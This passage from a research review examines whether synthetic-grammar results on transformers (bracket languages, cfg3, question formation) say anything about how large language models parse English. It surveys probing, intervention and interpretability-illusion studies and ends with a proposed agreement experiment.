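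### One method on both kinds of model

A more direct comparison applies the same method to a model of a formal language and a model of English. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) does this with methods that measure how strongly two tokens jointly affect a model's output. One method, group ablation, removes both tokens and measures how much the output changes. Another, the Shapley interaction index, averages the pair's joint effect over every selection of the other tokens.

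They first used a small recurrent network that distinguished valid strings of two bracket types from corrupted ones with perfect accuracy. To be right every time, the network had to respond to matching brackets, so a good method should find a strong interaction between them. Transformers gave similar results. They then took a RoBERTa model with extra training in judging whether English sentences are acceptable, and checked for interactions between each word and its head in an automatically produced dependency tree.

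The score is the average rank of the expected partner among all the tokens. It is 1 when the partner always has the strongest interaction and about 0.5 by chance. Each method also needs something to put in place of the tokens it removes. The table compares vectors of zeros with tokens sampled together from real text or valid strings:

| Method | Replacement | Brackets | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
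| Group ablation | zeros | 0.684 | 0.702 |
| Group ablation | sampled tokens | 0.938 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | zeros | 0.555 | 0.746 |
| Shapley interaction index | sampled tokens | 0.923 | 0.696 |

Group ablation with sampled tokens found matching brackets reliably but did no better than chance on English. The Shapley index with zeros was close to chance on brackets but did well on English. Both methods scored perfectly with a third replacement, which swaps each bracket for the same bracket of the other type, but this swap has no obvious equivalent for English words.

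Jumelet and Zuidema offer two explanations. The ranking of methods on brackets may not apply to English, or RoBERTa may depend less on dependency links than they expected. The two tests also measure different relations, since a closing bracket has one partner while an English word may interact with several others besides its head. The scores on RoBERTa were mostly well above chance, so its judgements still reflect dependency structure to some extent.

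This result suggests that a method for extracting trees without a probe could recover the cfg3 tree in the calibration proposed earlier and still fail on English. Group ablation with sampled tokens, for example, succeeded on brackets but failed on English. The Shapley index with zeros showed the reverse pattern, so a poor score on a synthetic grammar would not be enough reason to discard a method.

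## What can a synthetic-grammar result establish about a large model?

A result from a grammar-trained model can show what a transformer is able to do, and it can refute general claims about what every transformer must do. It can't show on its own that a large language model parses English the same way. Getting that far takes five claims, each stronger than the one before it:

| Claim | Evidence that tests it | What a synthetic result contributes |
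|---|---|---|
| A transformer can represent parses | A mathematical construction, or one trained model that does it | Enough by itself |
| Training finds such a representation when the data demand it | Models trained from scratch and tested on new structures | Enough for similar data and a similar objective |
| A model trained on language holds readable trees | Probes and other extraction methods, applied to that model | A check on whether the methods work |
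| The model uses those trees | Interventions on that model | Predictions of what an intervention should do |
| The model computes them by the same mechanism as a grammar-trained model | The same interventions on both kinds of model | Half of the comparison; without the other half, one must assume that data, objective and scale make no difference |

Researchers can look for parse trees in a language model, and intervene on them, without a synthetic grammar. Where they have done so, the direct results are stronger evidence about the model than an analogy with cfg3.

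### What a construction proves

A proof is enough to establish that transformers can represent parses. The one in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* covers grammars in which every token is the same number of rules, d, below the start symbol. No symbol can contain itself, and each nonterminal always produces the same number of symbols. For any such grammar, the paper constructs a transformer with d ordinary layers, followed by 5d + 7 feedforward layers without attention. Each of these feedforward layers needs at most

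```
4 · c · B · M²  neurons
```

where c is the number of tree shapes the grammar allows, B is the largest number of symbols in a rule, and M is the largest number of rules at any level.

Each ordinary layer has one attention head per tree shape. The shape fixes the positions of every constituent's parts, so the head attends to those positions. The layer's feedforward network then looks up which nonterminal the parts form, so each layer builds one level of the tree. The layers without attention work back down from the top to find which tokens can come next.

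The cost in depth is modest. Six levels of rules take six ordinary layers and 37 feedforward ones, however long the string is, whereas the construction by Zhao and colleagues needs more layers for longer sentences. The number of neurons is a bigger problem, because c can be enormous. Suppose the start symbol always produces two symbols, every other nonterminal produces two or three, and the rules allow every combination, which is possible with 12 rules per level. Three levels of rules then allow 144 tree shapes, and the formula gives about 250,000 neurons per layer. Six levels allow about 8 × 10⁵⁸ shapes. The paper acknowledges that its bound is not tight for realistic grammars such as the Penn Treebank's. The printed cfg3 grammar falls outside the theorem altogether, because its symbol 8 can produce either two tokens or three. (Splitting 8 into two symbols would fix this, at the price of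 more rules.)

The theorem doesn't cover training, and many other sets of weights could predict the same strings. A large enough transformer could even memorise a finite language, as the paper points out, so solutions with no grammar in them provably exist too. The constructed model only has to avoid impossible next tokens, while training rewards a model for getting the probabilities right. The constructed heads also attend to the same positions in every string, unlike the boundary-linking heads that Allen-Zhu and Li found, which respond to where the constituents of a particular string end. The paper likens the two kinds of head despite this difference.

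### When does training find structure?

A model can hardly predict cfg3f strings well without learning their structure, because local patterns predict them poorly. Such patterns are more useful for predicting English, so it matters whether a transformer learns a structural rule or a word-order rule when its training data fit both.

The usual test is question formation. To turn "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a model could move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or it could move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules pick "does", and the training questions include only sentences where the two rules agree. In the test sentences, the relative clause is on the subject, as in "my walrus who doesn't sing does move". Only moving the main clause's auxiliary gives a correct question here, because moving the first auxiliary gives "doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

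In experiments by McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), recurrent networks failed to learn the structural rule, and only networks that received the correct parse trees as input succeeded. Two later studies found that transformers failed too. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) attributed the transformers' failure largely to those studies ending training too early, when accuracy on familiar sentence types stopped improving. At that point, average accuracy on the new structures was still below 50%, but it reached roughly 80% with much longer training. Models with an intermediate number of layers succeeded most often, while the shallowest and deepest, with 2 and 10 layers, often failed. A larger model is therefore not necessarily more likely to find the structural rule, at least when the amount of data stays the same.

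The training objective also matters. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compared five objectives on question formation and similar tasks. Only language modelling, where the model predicts every token of both the sentence and the question, led consistently to the structural rule. On English questions it averaged 76% over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. The best alternative, at 60%, was a 12-layer model that differed only in being trained to predict the question but not the original sentence. On German questions and on passive sentences, this objective could match language modelling. Current large models mostly learn by predicting every token, so these results are more relevant to them than to BERT.

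Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the structural rule wins when it gives the simplest account of the whole dataset. They tested this on agreement, where a model could match the verb to its subject or to the most recent noun. They wrote a context-free grammar for the first rule and a regular grammar for the second. A regular grammar builds a sentence from left to right, one word at a time, without nested constituents. Each grammar's score is the sum of two logarithms, one for its simplicity and one for how probable it makes the data:

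| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free, verb matches subject | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Regular, verb matches latest noun | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any word class may follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the regular grammar fits slightly better but needs many more symbols and rules, so the context-free grammar has the better balance of fit and simplicity. With 12 types, the crudest grammar has the best balance. Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences from one dataset or the other behaved accordingly. Those trained on 120 types were nearly 100% accurate on sentences that only the structural rule gets right, while those trained on 12 types had no preference between the rules.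 Two datasets are a small basis for a general law. Still, the account predicts that English, which has far more than 120 sentence types, should favour structural rules more strongly, unless word meanings give a model an easier way to get the right answers.

Newer work supports the emphasis on variety. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) rebuilt COGS and a related dataset with more varied sentences. Earlier studies had found that transformers handle familiar words in new roles much better than new structures. The 2026 paper attributes that gap to the smaller variety of structures in the training data, and finds that new structures are not significantly harder otherwise.

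Chance also has a large effect. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained 80 transformers on question formation for each combination of model size and data mixture, and describes the results as bimodal, with runs clustering around two outcomes. A claim that transformers learn parse structure should therefore include how often they do, and Allen-Zhu and Li can't estimate this from a single run per experiment.

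None of these models learned from natural text, but *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) cites several studies in which pretraining on natural text gave models a preference for structural rules. In one of them, the preference developed more readily when training began with simpler language, such as speech to children. These studies are direct evidence about language-trained models. They suggest that generalizing from synthetic data to English is reasonable for this preference, but they don't show how the models carry out the rules.

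### Readable trees without structural behaviour

In the same experiments, Murty and colleagues used tree projections, a method they had introduced a year earlier, to find the tree-shaped computation closest to what each model does. In every model, the trees moved towards the correct parses during training, whether or not the model learned the structural rule. Models of the most successful depth differed from the others in how closely their computation followed a tree. A good match with the correct parse is therefore weak evidence that a model will use that parse.

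Ahuja and colleagues found two competing solutions inside one network. They took a model partway through training, when it got 30% of the new question types right, and searched for attention heads to switch off without changing any other weights. One selection left a structural solution with 100% accuracy on the new types, and another left a network that followed the word-order rule perfectly and scored 0%. The search used 100 of the test sentences, but two controls are evidence that it did not simply create the structural solution. It found neither solution in networks with random weights, and it found no structural solution in models whose extra training examples had favoured the word-order rule.

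When 10,000 of the training examples fitted only the structural rule, the word-order solution never appeared. Both solutions seem to persist because the data are ambiguous. English is often ambiguous in this way, so a probe could find a structural solution in a language model even when the model's output on a given sentence comes from a surface rule. The experiments on BERT's clause boundaries are better evidence that a model uses the structure, because they changed the structure and observed the output.

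### From a pattern to an algorithm

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a strong reason not to conclude that a language model runs the same parsing algorithm as grammar-trained models, even if it has similar boundary-linking heads.

In one study, researchers trained small two-layer transformers on strings with two types of nested bracket, at most four levels deep. The textbook method keeps a stack of open brackets, and an attention head that imitated it would attend to the most recent unmatched one. Every model predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not show this attention pattern. Across 40 random initializations, the attention weights on a 16-bracket example differed between models by an average of 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the model encoded position. Random attention patterns differ by 2.85 on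 the same measure.

Such different patterns can all work because matching brackets can cancel out. Suppose each opening bracket adds a vector to a running total, and its matching closing bracket subtracts the same vector. After "[", only the vector for "[" remains, so the next closing bracket must be "]". If the vectors also record depth, the model can pick out the innermost open bracket in a longer string. Wen and colleagues prove that this works even when attention is spread evenly over all earlier tokens, and models they trained with even attention were over 99% accurate.

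This finding is the bracket counterpart of the fixed-attention result on cfg3. Stack-like attention doesn't prove that a model uses a stack, and a model without it may still track nesting correctly. The parallel is limited because brackets mark their own constituent ends, so they require much less parsing than cfg3. When the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth, the variation in one version fell to 0.24, so tighter constraints can narrow the range of solutions. A harder grammar might also narrow it, but nobody has measured this for boundary-linking heads.

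The models also did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned the correct parsing algorithm. Accuracy on long strings improved when training included an extra penalty that encouraged matching brackets to cancel each other out.

A description of a mechanism can also be accurate on familiar data and wrong elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by running a simplified model that served as the description. They trained two-layer models on brackets of 20 types nested up to 10 deep, then reduced the number of dimensions in the vectors that a head compares to set its attention weights. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket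 patterns. On new patterns, the original model was almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's.

The opposite error occurred when they replaced the head's attention with a simple rule that puts all the weight on the token it attends to most. The rule matched the original model except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where the original was about 75% accurate and the rule did slightly better. Summarising the head as "attends to the last unmatched bracket" would therefore have overestimated the model. Summarising a head as one that links constituent ends could lead to the same error, especially since the bias in Allen-Zhu and Li's models is only a tendency.

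Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models of computer code. Simplified heads matched the original more closely on Java, the training language, than on three other programming languages. For words that had already appeared in the code, simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues to the right bracket. English has many such clues too, so ordinary sentences may be poor for detecting a wrong account of parsing.

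Simplifying a model's representations can also remove information that matters. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a small network's two main dimensions were enough to recover an easy feature perfectly, but recovery of a harder feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. Interventions can similarly miss effects if they are tested only on familiar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), researchers switched off attention heads that they had classified by their behaviour on familiar inputs. Accuracy on those inputs hardly changed, but accuracy on unfamiliar ones tended to fall. A test for a parsing mechanism therefore needs structures that the model has not seen in training.

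### How strong is the evidence on language models?

Graichen and colleagues review direct evidence from 337 articles, collected up to July 2025, which report 3,074 separate results. Of those results, 58% concern BERT or its variants. English is the only language in 69% of the articles.

This is solid evidence that BERT-like models hold readable syntactic information about English, but much weaker evidence about how models use that information, because only 19% of the studies used interventions. Among the 140 studies of internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. However, the studies varied too much for Graichen and colleagues to combine them into an account of what the mechanisms are.

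Relying on BERT also makes these results harder to compare with those from left-to-right grammar-trained models, because both the training objective and the training data differ.

### What synthetic grammars are good for

The strongest conclusions from synthetic data are negative, because a single counterexample can refute a general claim without any assumption about English. The fixed-attention models on cfg3 and the bracket models are both such counterexamples.

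A known grammar also lets researchers test their methods, but Jumelet and Zuidema's results show that how well a method performs on brackets may not predict how well it performs on English.

Experimenters can also change one property of the data while holding the rest fixed. In the question experiments, adding unambiguous examples removed the word-order solution. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* introduces a filter that sets the maximum distance at which two tokens in a string can correlate. Transformers learned the longer-range correlations one level of the tree at a time, and comparing models trained with different filters helped show which parts of the attention handled which level. Experimenters can't filter English this cleanly. In linguistics, Millière makes the related argument that controlled training combined with causal interventions could constrain hypotheses about how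 people acquire language.

Finally, synthetic work supplies hypotheses specific enough for experiments on English models to refute.

### An experiment on both kinds of model

Testing for a shared mechanism requires defining it first. Suppose a model stores a record of each constituent at its last token, and attention heads at the ends of later constituents read the record from there. In "the guard near the door often", where the next word should be "smiles" rather than "smile", a head at "often" would then get the subject's number from "door", the last word of the subject, whereas a head that tracks the subject noun would get it from "guard".

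The experiment would train transformers of the same size and design to predict the next token, some on English text and others on text from a recursive grammar with English word order and number agreement. Each kind of data would get at least ten random initializations. The experimenter would run each model on the example and on a copy that begins "the guards", then rerun the singular version, replacing only the information passed from "door" to "often" with the corresponding information from the plural copy. A separate run would do the same for "guard".

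The experimenter measures how far each replacement moves the log odds of "smiles" over "smile" towards a full reversal, as in Yao and colleagues' agreement experiments. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a shift counts as success.

A second pair of sentence openings tests whether the record describes a phrase or just repeats a noun's number. "The guard near the doctor often" needs a singular verb, and "the guard and the doctor often" needs a plural one, although both nouns are singular in each. If "doctor" holds a record of the whole subject, replacing the information passed from "doctor" to "often" should change the verb the model predicts. If the model has only learned that "and" signals a plural, the information should come from "and".

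Several controls would be necessary:

- Replacing what "often" reads from "near" or the second "the" should have little effect. Otherwise the model may be copying the number to every word, with no special role for constituent ends.
- The distance between "door" and the verb should vary, so that a head that always attends to the previous word can't pass the test.
- A third set of models should learn a grammar in which every verb agrees with the first noun, whatever the structure. If the method points to "door" in these models too, it can't distinguish a constituent record from a copied number.
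- The experimenter should identify the relevant heads on simple sentences, then test them on deeper nesting and on types of phrase that played no part in the search.

If both kinds of model passed both tests, and the attention heads involved also worked on the new structures, that would be real evidence that the two kinds share a mechanism for agreement, at least in models of that size. Extending the claim to a large model would require repeating the interventions on that model, which is possible if its weights are public.

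The claim would fail if the English models took the subject's number from "guard" and "and", and replacing the information at the end of the subject had little effect. This would hold however accurately a probe could read the models' parse trees. The claim would also fail if the grammar-trained models did not depend on their constituent ends, because the models it was based on would then lack the proposed mechanism. If the English models relied partly on those two words and partly on the end of the subject, they would share a component with the grammar-trained models but not the whole method.
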